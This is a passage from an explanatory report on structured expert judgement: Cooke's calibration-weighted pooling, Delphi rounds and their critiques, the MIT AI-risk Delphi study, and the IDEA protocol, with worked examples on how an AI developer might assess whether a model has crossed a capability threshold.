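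The guarantee holds only over a long run of questions, and ten is not many. It also assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, so the proof does not cover someone who thinks one disputed assumption could make them wrong about all of them at once. Cooke warns that the guarantee fails if the analyst sets the cut-off after seeing the scores, making it low enough to keep everyone in.

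A more serious gap for AI developers is that the score covers only the calibration questions. An employee could answer those honestly, earn a large weight, and then understate the danger on the target question. She would need to tell the two kinds of question apart, and Hanea and Nane expect experts to recognise some calibration questions that ask about the past. Calibration questions about the near future are harder to spot, especially if the organisers mix them at random with the target questions. Using them makes strategic answers harder to give but can't rule them out, because the true answer to the target question, which would expose her, may never be known.

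### The record since 2006

In 2008, Cooke and Goossens released the data from 45 early studies as a public database at Delft. These studies varied widely in design, using from 4 to 77 experts and from 5 to 55 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore concentrated on 33 later studies, conducted between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

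Most individual experts were poorly calibrated, even though all were established specialists answering questions about their own fields. In their 2018 review of the same studies, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts (27%) had calibration scores above 0.05, the conventional level for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half scored below 0.005.

Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights produced a score below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies, and that score was 0.04. This is probably because overconfident experts disagree, so the average of their narrow distributions is wide enough to include the truth. Any replacement for equal weights therefore has to improve on a method that already works fairly well.

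Performance weights improved on equal weights, at least on the questions that determined the weights. Colson and Cooke compared the methods on a combined score, calibration multiplied by information, and some version of performance weighting beat equal weights in all but one study, which had only four experts. In a typical study, the combined score was 3.4 times as high with global weights as with equal weights. It would have been 1.8 times as high as with equal weights if the best single expert had received all the weight.

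Cooke later extended the collection to 58 studies with 615 experts. By his count, item weights had the higher combined score in 53, the higher information score in 56, and the higher calibration score in only 45, so the advantage comes more reliably from narrower ranges than from better calibration. Hanea and Nane reach a similar view after disregarding differences in calibration too small to be meaningful. Of 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, they judged performance weights clearly better calibrated in 51% and equal weights better in 8%, with no meaningful difference in the rest.

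### Clemen's objection and the tests that followed

All these comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because they score the method on the same questions that set the weights. Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. The ideal test would use the true answers to the target questions, but these were available in only two of the 45 early studies and in none of the 33 later ones. Clemen instead removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the pooled distribution predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about a fifth of the time.

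Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, which he shows with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have performed equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times her colleague's weight on the remaining nine tosses. The pooled chance of heads rises to 68%, which leaves 32% for the removed tail that the combination is supposed to predict. Removing a head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood falls to about a hundredth of what the original equal weights would give.

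The bias is real, since leaving out a question always helps whoever answered it badly. But it probably affects every test that divides a fixed set of questions, including those Cooke prefers. If so, performance weights had to overcome it in the later tests too.

Those tests use one group of calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Lin and Cheng first found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended their analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke respond that Lin and Cheng never reported checking their code against Excalibur, the standard software, and that some of their values differ greatly from published ones. Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible division of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45.

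Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's code to their 33 studies, using 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which a study with ten questions has 45. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. The combined score was typically 1.4 times as high as with equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used both to set the weights and to test them.

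The result depends on how many of the questions are used to set the weights. Performance weights won in 26 studies when 80% of the questions were used, but in only 23 when the results were averaged over all possible divisions, and in an unremarkable 19 when 20% were used. Colson and Cooke have a sensible reason for preferring 80%, because a handful of answers can't identify the better experts and the resulting weights hardly resemble those in the full study. Still, reporting only the 26 makes performance weights look better than the full results do.

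In the update to 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights outscored equal weights in 42, with a combined score typically 1.6 times as high. On the held-back questions, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.50. Performance weights were therefore slightly worse calibrated on new questions, but scored higher overall because they were more informative. They suit decisions that need a narrow range, though a developer whose main fear is missing a dangerous capability might reasonably prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

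### Whether the weights earn their cost

Bolger and Rowe argued in *Risk Analysis* in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. If they are right, finding calibration questions is wasted effort. Cooke replied in the same issue, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the question.

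Cooke has the stronger argument on whether experts differ. The results of the tests described earlier, which shuffled answers among panel members, are hard to explain if expertise can't be measured at all. But Cooke and colleagues also estimate from those tests that in about a fifth of panels the differences may be only noise, in which case the weights would add nothing.

How much the weights add elsewhere depends on what the organisers want. For a central estimate, combining full distributions with equal weights already cut errors by the factor of 1.46 given earlier, and item weights raised that factor to 1.65. The weights therefore reduced the typical error by a further factor of only about 1.13, even on the questions used to set them. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges, which requires no calibration questions.

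Cooke and colleagues say the work is less demanding than it looks. Most of the effort goes into writing clear target questions, which organisers should do anyway, and a clear target question often suggests related measurements that can be used for calibration. They think it is harder to find an analyst who understands the statistics well enough to explain the method to experts and clients.

Simpler ways of weighting experts have not worked well. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review cites work by Burgman and colleagues on six panels whose members rated one another's expertise. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication records but not with how well members answered. A company that gave its senior scientists more weight would risk the same mistake. Equal weights look like the better fallback, and organisers can still ask calibration questions and publish the scores.

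Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists still disagree about how best to elicit and combine judgements. Much of the evidence for calibration-weighted pooling comes from Cooke and his collaborators, though the data are public, so others can check it.

### Too few questions, too few experts

With ten calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect, on average, only half a true value in each of her outer bins. Cooke accepts that so few answers can reveal only large differences between experts. He defends the number as a compromise that avoids exhausting the panel, and points out that experts on a panel usually do differ that much. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

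That answers the concern about telling A from B, but not the concern about telling apart two reasonably good experts. Hanea and Nane imagine two people who give identical ranges on ten questions. One of them also gets four of the medians exactly right, but her score drops from 0.83 to 0.39 because of how true values equal to the median are binned. Hanea and Nane conclude that such a difference means little. Yet if the two were equally informative, the weighting formula would give the one with the higher score more than twice the weight of the one with better medians. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop lasting a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

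It isn't clear that more questions would favour performance weights. In Cooke's collection of 58 studies, the three with 20 or more calibration questions all had lower calibration scores under performance weights than under equal weights. Three studies are weak evidence, and Colson and Cooke found no correlation between the number of calibration questions and performance on held-back questions. They found that performance weights did better when the panel's best expert was well calibrated.

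Calibration weighting sometimes gives all the weight to one expert, as item weights did in 13 of the 33 studies and global weights did in 15. An organisation that convenes a panel of ten and then reports one member's opinion may struggle to persuade anyone that it consulted a panel. Hanea and Nane reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because another expert has often contributed the same knowledge and because all the experts' answers help to set the range of possible values. In a study of ice sheets, two experts held all the weight, but removing a third, whose weight was zero, still cut the calibration score of the pooled answer from 0.7 to 0.3.

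Cooke and colleagues report that performance weights have their largest advantage over equal weights on held-back questions when one expert takes all the weight. In those studies, the combined score was typically twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. Domination by one expert is therefore often a sign that she is much better than the rest.

Which expert receives the weight can depend on which questions the organisers happened to ask. In another ice-sheet study, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests validate the method rather than any particular set of weights. For a decision that could depend on one person's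 estimate, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 or 0.01 seems safer than the optimised one, since it spreads the weight among everyone with acceptable calibration.

### What the saved scores add to a record

If the organisers save every expert's percentiles, the true values and the scores, an outsider can recompute the weights and the pooled answer, and see how the answer changes under a different method. If one specialist's large weight had raised the pooled figure, as in the earlier example of five experts, a reader could check whether the specialist's scores justified that weight, try another cut-off, or remove the specialist altogether. The free program Excalibur recalculates the scores with each expert left out in turn.

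The record should also state the analyst's choice of cut-off, global or item weights, and background range for each question, and name the software used. Colson and Cooke found that several researchers who wrote their own versions of the classical model got results that disagreed with Excalibur's, and that Eggstaff's code contained errors that were discovered only after publication. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions, which would let readers judge whether the calibration questions are similar enough to the target questions.

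Scores can also show that a whole panel is unreliable. In one study in Cooke's collection, five experts answered ten calibration questions, and their pooled distribution had a calibration score of about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights. No choice of weights could have made that panel reliable, and the problem would have gone unnoticed without the calibration questions.

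Poor calibration becomes easier to detect as an expert answers more questions. An expert whose true values fall 2, 3, 3, 2 across the bins on ten questions scores 0.10, which could easily be bad luck. If she kept up that pattern over three panels and 30 questions, her score would be about 0.0003, too low for luck to be a plausible explanation. Anyone comparing her with an expert who has answered only ten questions should therefore calculate both scores as though *N* were ten. Information scores don't carry over between panels in this way, since they depend on what the other experts said.

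## Delphi rounds

Cooke's weighting formula treats each expert's answer as final, but the Delphi method lets experts see what their colleagues said and answer again. It also requires no calibration questions. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, were testing how well groups of experts predict. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that its purpose was to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

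The method has four features:

- Anonymity: experts answer separately, and nobody on the panel learns who said what.
- Repeated rounds: experts answer the same question at least twice.
- Controlled feedback: the organisers decide what the experts see between rounds, usually a summary of the answers and some of the reasons.
- A statistical summary: the group's answer is a median or another calculated figure, so nobody has to negotiate an agreed text.

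Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, counts only three because he treats the rounds and the feedback as one feature.

According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer first asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The highest initial answer, 5,000, was 100 times the lowest, 50. After further rounds the answers ranged from 167 to 360, a roughly twofold difference, but nobody knows whether this range was closer to the truth.

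### One question, two rounds

The five security specialists from the earlier example gave probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% that more than 20 of the 100 graduates would succeed. In a Delphi study, each would privately send the organiser her figure and a short reason.

The organiser then tells all five that the median is 10% and that the middle half of the answers, called the interquartile range, runs from 10% to 20%. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts outside that range, here the specialists who said 5% and 60%, must defend or reconsider their answers. The first argues that graduates will break into one machine and then get stuck. The other points out that the test network runs software with a published flaw, which the model can explain how to exploit. The organiser circulates both arguments without names, and everyone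 answers again.

| Specialist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason given in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | Had not known about the flaw |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | The flaw makes the first step easier |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | Had already allowed for the flaw |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | None |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | "Happy to move closer to the group" |
| Median | 10% | 15% | |
| Mean | 21% | 17% | |

The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 55 points to 20. But the median has risen while the mean has fallen, so a developer that had not chosen its pooling rule in advance could report that the panel had become either more or less worried. The interquartile range is 10% to 20% in both rounds, so a report that gave only this range would not show the largest change any panel member made.

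A complete file would contain the question, the dated answers from both rounds, the specialists' unedited comments, and the summary the organiser sent out.

### Agreement and accuracy

A panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, recalls a panel of seven that tried to predict the 1952 US presidential election. After four rounds it had converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

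It is easy to get a Delphi panel's answers to converge. Dalkey found convergence in most of RAND's experiments, mainly between the first and second rounds, although some early panels split into two groups instead. He also found that accuracy, where it could be checked, tended to improve with repeated rounds. But Sackman objects that RAND's accuracy tests relied mainly on almanac questions and on non-experts, such as college students.

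The broadest evidence comes from a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. They compared Delphi with groups whose members answered once, without contact, before researchers combined their answers. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce 12 or more wins out of 14 less than 1% of the time. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Chance would produce at least five wins out of six about 11% of the time.

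Unlike most of the evidence on calibration weights, these last studies compare a protocol with ordinary face-to-face discussion. There are only eight of them, though, and a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the improvements. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group procedures, and they warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, notes that validation studies are few and often don't describe the relevant conditions.

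A study from 1966 shows why those conditions matter. Campbell randomly assigned graduate students to Delphi panels or discussion groups and asked them to forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi panels were more accurate. But Sackman points out that the discussion groups had no leader and that Campbell gave them a fixed time for each indicator, whether or not they had finished. A developer's review committee has a chair and can talk for as long as it likes, so Campbell's result is little evidence that Delphi would outperform the committee. Sackman also cites a study by Farquhar in which Delphi did much worse than face-to-face groups at estimating how many people a software project would need.

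### Why people change their answers

Sackman thinks that experts in a Delphi study revise their answers mostly to conform, rather than because they have learned something, as advocates of Delphi hope. He supports this with an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif showed people a point of light in a dark room, which appeared to drift although it was stationary. People who judged on their own how far it moved gave very different answers. Once they heard one another's estimates, their answers converged within about three sessions.

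In a 1938 experiment, McGregor asked 246 people to predict how many members the US Communist Party would have the following year. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He then gave them past membership figures that he had secretly multiplied by five, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. Another group, which received the correct figures, mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000, so the misled group had agreed closely on a number about five times too high.

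Neither experiment reproduces a Delphi panel. Sherif's participants had nothing to learn from one another because there was no movement to observe, and McGregor's had good reason to trust what looked like official statistics. A result from Delphi research itself is more damaging. According to Sackman, Dalkey reported in 1969 that showing people the group medians alone produced as much consensus as showing them the medians with reasons. Convergence therefore can't show that anyone found the reasons convincing.

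Conformity alone can't easily explain the gains in accuracy. If every expert moved halfway towards the median, the answers would bunch together but the median would not change. For the median to improve, experts must move by different amounts, with the better informed tending to move less. In the example, the median rose because specialist 2 took account of the flaw and moved up to 15%, while specialist 4 stayed at 20%. Specialist 5's downward revision did not affect the median, but it accounts for the whole fall in the mean.

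### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He wanted institutions, companies and governments to stop using it until somebody had validated it experimentally.

He objected to vague questions as well as conformity. Experts asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace could reasonably give any date from the spread of the printing press to the twenty-first century, depending on how they understood the phrase. He also thought Delphi encouraged snap judgements. As a panellist in a study for Bell Canada, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the organisers he had no confidence in his answers.

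Sackman's complaint about anonymity matters most for an auditable record. No panellist is accountable for the result, since each can blame the others, and the organiser can say that he only reported the panel's views. Organisers also choose which comments to circulate, so they can steer opinion. Sackman also expected panellists to exaggerate the importance of the field they were assessing, since they usually work in it.

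Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, dismissed the critique as a vituperative attack based almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* filled an issue with responses in 1975. Rowe and Wright's review better answers the charge that nobody had validated the method, though it came 25 years later and rests on studies of mixed quality. Organisers can correct vague wording and rushed answers, which are faults of particular questionnaires. They can also reduce the accountability problem by publishing the panel's names separately from its answers, as Cooke and Goossens recommend. Sackman's point about conformity is harder to answer, because a Delphi study by definition shows experts the group's opinion. The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi, keeps this feature but adds an open discussion between two private estimates.

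### The MIT study of AI risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

The researchers recruited participants through a database of experts, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two channels, 163 (20%) took part. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The largest group came from universities, and only nine of those who named an employer worked for a frontier AI company.

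The experts chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming they would add "pragmatic" ones. They also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of organisation or person were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of organisation or person was for addressing it.

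The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers. A language model condensed some of the comments into summaries. Of the participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. Their average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With pragmatic safeguards, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts generally judged users and the public most vulnerable, but held the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible.

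Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of privacy, so 21.5% is not the panel's estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The 95% interval around that figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts. It doesn't mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of lying between those values. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief and acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

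The ranking is also less reliable than it looks. The top three risks have the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, and the fifth scores 3.44. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so a different group judged each one. Over-reliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list.

Some of Sackman's complaints apply here too. Saeri and colleagues deliberately defined "pragmatic" safeguards only briefly, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The average participant claimed expertise in about eight risks, and each risk required dozens of judgements, so some answers were probably quick.

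Although the study relies on repeated rounds, the paper's main text does not report how far the answers moved between them. The team says that all its data are public, so others could calculate the movement if the files preserve each person's answers by round. Even then, unchanged answers would be hard to interpret, because the organisers pre-filled later questionnaires with participants' previous responses. This saved participants time, but a rating that someone reconsidered and kept would look the same as one they skipped over.

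The rule for consensus is also unclear. For vulnerability and responsibility, at least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median. The share that also had to match the median exactly is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. Anyone reproducing the list of agreed items would have to find out which threshold the team used.

### From broad risks to one model

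The MIT results could help a developer decide which dangers its thresholds should cover, but the results can't show whether its newest model has crossed a threshold. The chance of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" by 2030 depends on every model released before then, who uses them, and what governments do, so a panel could raise its estimate of this risk without learning anything about a particular model.

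To judge one model, organisers would have to name the version and replace harm over five years with an observable result, such as the number of graduates who gain access to the test network. The panel would need the model's test results and preferably time to use it. Organisers would also have to choose panellists for their knowledge of the ability in question. Before the first round, they would have to set the pooled figure at which the developer would treat the threshold as crossed. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has asked panels narrower questions of this sort about cyberattacks.

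Three monthly rounds would be slow for a developer waiting to release a model. Since most convergence happens between the first two rounds, a small panel could probably stop after the second.

### What an auditor can establish

An auditor could confirm from the file on the five specialists that specialist 5 cut her estimate from 60% to 30% after seeing the group's figures, and that she gave agreement with the group as her reason. That looks like deference. If she had written "I accept that most graduates would get stuck after the first machine", it would look like persuasion, but the auditor would still have only her word for it. People may not know why they changed their minds, and an employee who deferred to her colleagues may prefer to give a technical reason.

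An auditor also can't establish from the file that 30% is a better estimate than 60%. Specialist 5 may have been the only one who understood the flaw, in which case the second round made the panel's mean worse. The auditor should therefore look at the first answers as well as the last. Sackman observes that only the first round collects independent opinions, because everyone has seen the group's view by the second.

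Dropouts can also create an appearance of agreement. If specialist 5 had left after the first round and the other four had kept their answers, the mean would have fallen from 21% to about 11% without anyone changing their mind. In the MIT study, 58 people did not complete all three rounds. Organisers should record when each person left and their last answer, and show how the result changes when those answers are included.

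Organisers can make the remaining evidence more useful with little extra work. They could require a reason from everyone in the second round, including those who don't change their estimates, and ask each expert privately whether she believes her revised figure or is merely willing to accept it. They should also keep the original comments beside the versions they circulated, so that an auditor can see whether they left out an inconvenient argument or a language model's summary distorted it. If the panel answers calibration questions in both rounds, the organisers can score the two sets separately to see whether revising made these experts more accurate.

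## The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) includes an open discussion, which is meant to reveal when experts have read the question differently. Members of a Delphi panel never talk to one another, so they may not find this out.

Conservation scientists often need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how quickly koalas are declining across Australia. Hemming and Burgman's *Who to Trust?* explains that conservation projects can rarely afford to bring experts together or hire a trained facilitator. Many instead rely on one well-qualified person, or on labels such as "good" and "poor". In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues trace the protocol to requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity (keeping out foreign pests and diseases). Organisers can run the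 protocol entirely by email. Researchers have since used it to predict wars and elections, to estimate how well African wildlife survives on farmland, and to study AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### The procedure

The organisers start by recruiting 10 to 20 people. The main requirement is that each can understand the questions. The guide also recommends variety in age, gender, background and specialism, in the hope that different people will make different mistakes. A panel on the 100 graduates might include someone who teaches novice programmers as well as professional security testers.

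The organisers explain the questions in an introductory call. Panel members then research the questions. They may consult any source and talk to anyone outside the panel, but not to each other. Each member then privately submits a first set of estimates. The guide advises organisers to hold back past data until the discussion, because people tend to anchor, meaning their estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen.

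The organisers plot everyone's answers under codenames, and the panel discusses them. A facilitator picks out contrasting estimates, asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and clears up ambiguous wording. The experts don't have to reach agreement. Each then privately gives a second estimate. The organisers average these, send the result to the panel for approval, and publish it with the individual second-round answers.

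The usual formula averages the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. This resembles averaging percentiles, which Cooke and colleagues called a severe mistake. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that the formula did poorly in large tests on Cooke's database, but they keep it because it is quick, participants understand it, and it requires no assumption about the shape of anyone's distribution. That may be reasonable for a conservation project with no statistician. A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous would have the resources to fit distributions and average those instead. The protocol allows this because it does not prescribe a formula.

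### Four questions for a quantity, three for a probability

For a quantity, each expert answers four questions in a fixed order. On the graduates, they would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number who would succeed?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

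Asking for the extremes first makes people consider how they might be wrong before they commit to a best guess. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage ranges too wide to be useful, such as 0 to 100. Confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside her own range, which people seldom believe. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who devised the format, found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the organisers fixed it.

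The format is easier to answer than a request for percentiles, but it provides less information. The best guess could be a mean, a median or the most likely value. An expert who is 80% confident in her range also hasn't said how the other 20% divides between values above and below it. Her four answers therefore don't define the probability distribution that the classical model needs.

For a single event, such as whether more than 20 graduates will succeed, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. Specialist 4 might answer 10%, 35% and 20%. There is no fourth question because it would ask how probable she thinks her own probability is, which confuses people. It's unclear what the 10% and 35% mean, since no outcome of a one-off event could show that her range was wrong. Hanea and colleagues accept this criticism and say the bounds are mainly meant to improve the expert's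 thinking about her best estimate.

### Putting ranges on the same footing

Suppose two specialists both give a lowest value of 4, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 25. One is 60% confident that the truth lies in that range and the other is 100% confident. The answers look identical, but the less confident specialist is much less sure. Before plotting or averaging the ranges, the organisers convert both to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest, best and highest values, *C* is the expert's stated confidence and *S* is the common level, then

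new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

| | Stated range | Confidence | *S*/*C* | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident specialist | 4 to 25 | 60% | 1.33 | 2 to 30 |
| More confident specialist | 4 to 25 | 100% | 0.80 | 5.2 to 22 |
| Average | | | | 3.6 to 26 |

The best guess stays at 10. If the formula produces an impossible value, such as fewer than zero graduates, the organisers cut the range off at the nearest possible value.

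Stretching a range in proportion to confidence is an approximation. If the less confident specialist's beliefs followed a bell curve, her range would have to grow by about 52% to go from 60% to 80% confidence, rather than the 33% that proportional stretching gives. Organisers following the protocol therefore show experts their converted ranges and tell them to correct any that misstate their beliefs. For an auditable record, they should save both the original and converted ranges, since otherwise an outsider can't tell how much of a range came from the expert and how much from the conversion.

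### Status and accuracy

The protocol recruits widely because credentials predict accuracy poorly. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on the six workshops mentioned earlier, which involved 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, from 0 to 10, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field.

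Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.85, even though in some workshops most participants had only heard one another give a one-minute introduction. The ratings did not predict accuracy well. Across the six workshops, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative figure means that higher-status participants tended to be more accurate. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

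That does not prove that status is worthless. The workshops had only 13 to 25 participants each, too few to detect a modest relationship reliably, and nine of the twelve correlations were negative. Combining the workshops gives a correlation of about −0.2 in each round, just short of significance. Status would then account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far too little to justify relying on the most senior person. After discussion, the group's average roughly matched or beat the best-regarded member in all but one workshop, where that member was slightly more accurate.

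Similarly, in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, forecasters did slightly worse on studies in their own specialism than on others, although the difference could have been chance. They were also more optimistic about their own area.

### The Great Barrier Reef test

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the fullest test of the protocol on measurable quantities. The researchers asked participants to predict 14 measurements that monitoring programmes would soon make on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature, coral disease and the density of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish. Of the 305 people invited, 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. The researchers randomly divided participants into eight groups and ran the exercise remotely over five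 weeks. They could score only 13 of the questions because the agency counting stranded turtles changed its methods.

They scored accuracy and calibration separately. Accuracy depended only on the best guess. For each question, they rescaled the guesses and the true value so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. If *b* is the guess's position and *x* the truth's, the error is |log₁₀((*x* + 1)/(*b* + 1))|, averaged over the questions. A perfect score is 0, and an error of 0.04 means missing by about a tenth of the scale when the truth is near the bottom. Calibration was the share of 80% ranges that contained the truth, so the ideal was 80%. They also measured the width of each range as a share of the full spread of answers.

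| | Median error of best guess | Median share of ranges containing the truth | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, round 1 | 0.042 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Groups, round 1 | 0.031 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Groups, round 2 | 0.027 | 77% | 0.20 |

Averaging people's first answers, given before any discussion, cut the typical error by about a quarter but did not improve calibration. The second round cut the groups' error by about another eighth and brought their calibration close to ideal without widening their ranges. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from averaging, which any protocol with separate estimates would provide.

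The gain in calibration is smaller than it looks. With 13 questions, moving from 69% to 77% means capturing one more true value. Four groups captured one more, one captured one fewer, and three did not change, for a net gain of three out of 104 ranges.

Individuals gained more clearly from revising than groups did. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, and 67% of the typical person's changes were improvements. For the groups' averages, the figure was only 52%, although the improvements outweighed the setbacks overall.

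Two of the questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies collecting the data had reviewed them, and Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest of these gains mostly to clearer wording. The study also had no control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so a second look alone might have produced part of the benefit.

In an example in the practical guide, a group estimated the number of starfish per two-minute survey tow. One participant's answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.50 or less. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. But Australian marine scientists treat 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so the revised estimate still wrongly indicated one. A panel judging whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold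 could make the same kind of error.

### Four years of forecasts

Hanea and colleagues tested the three-question format in the US intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Over four years, 150 participants, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, worked in groups of about ten to forecast political, economic and military events. There were 155 questions, and nobody answered more than 96. Most people's Brier scores improved after discussion, and those who posted more comments and shared more sources tended to be more accurate. This doesn't establish that commenting or sharing sources helped, since diligent people probably do more of both and also forecast better. As in the Reef study, there was no control group.

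Participants also narrowed their ranges after discussion, but the team found no reliable relationship between narrower ranges and better forecasts. The narrowing also had little to do with how much people took part. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident because they saw other people's ranges, much as Sackman feared would happen with Delphi. An organiser should therefore not treat narrower second-round ranges as evidence that a panel has learned something.

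The team also put the previous year's best forecasters together in a "super-group" without telling them. This group had the best average score every year, though its lead was not statistically significant in 2013–14, the year for which the paper gives detailed results. Weighting its members' forecasts by calibration improved its score slightly further, but this gain was not significant either, and it was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. An earlier paper, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), reports that IDEA did well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes.

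In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues later applied Cooke's weights to the Reef answers. The weights could improve the pooled judgements, but nobody could guarantee this beforehand. Hemming and colleagues leave decision-makers to judge whether weighting is worth the effort of writing calibration questions.

### Loud voices and shared mistakes

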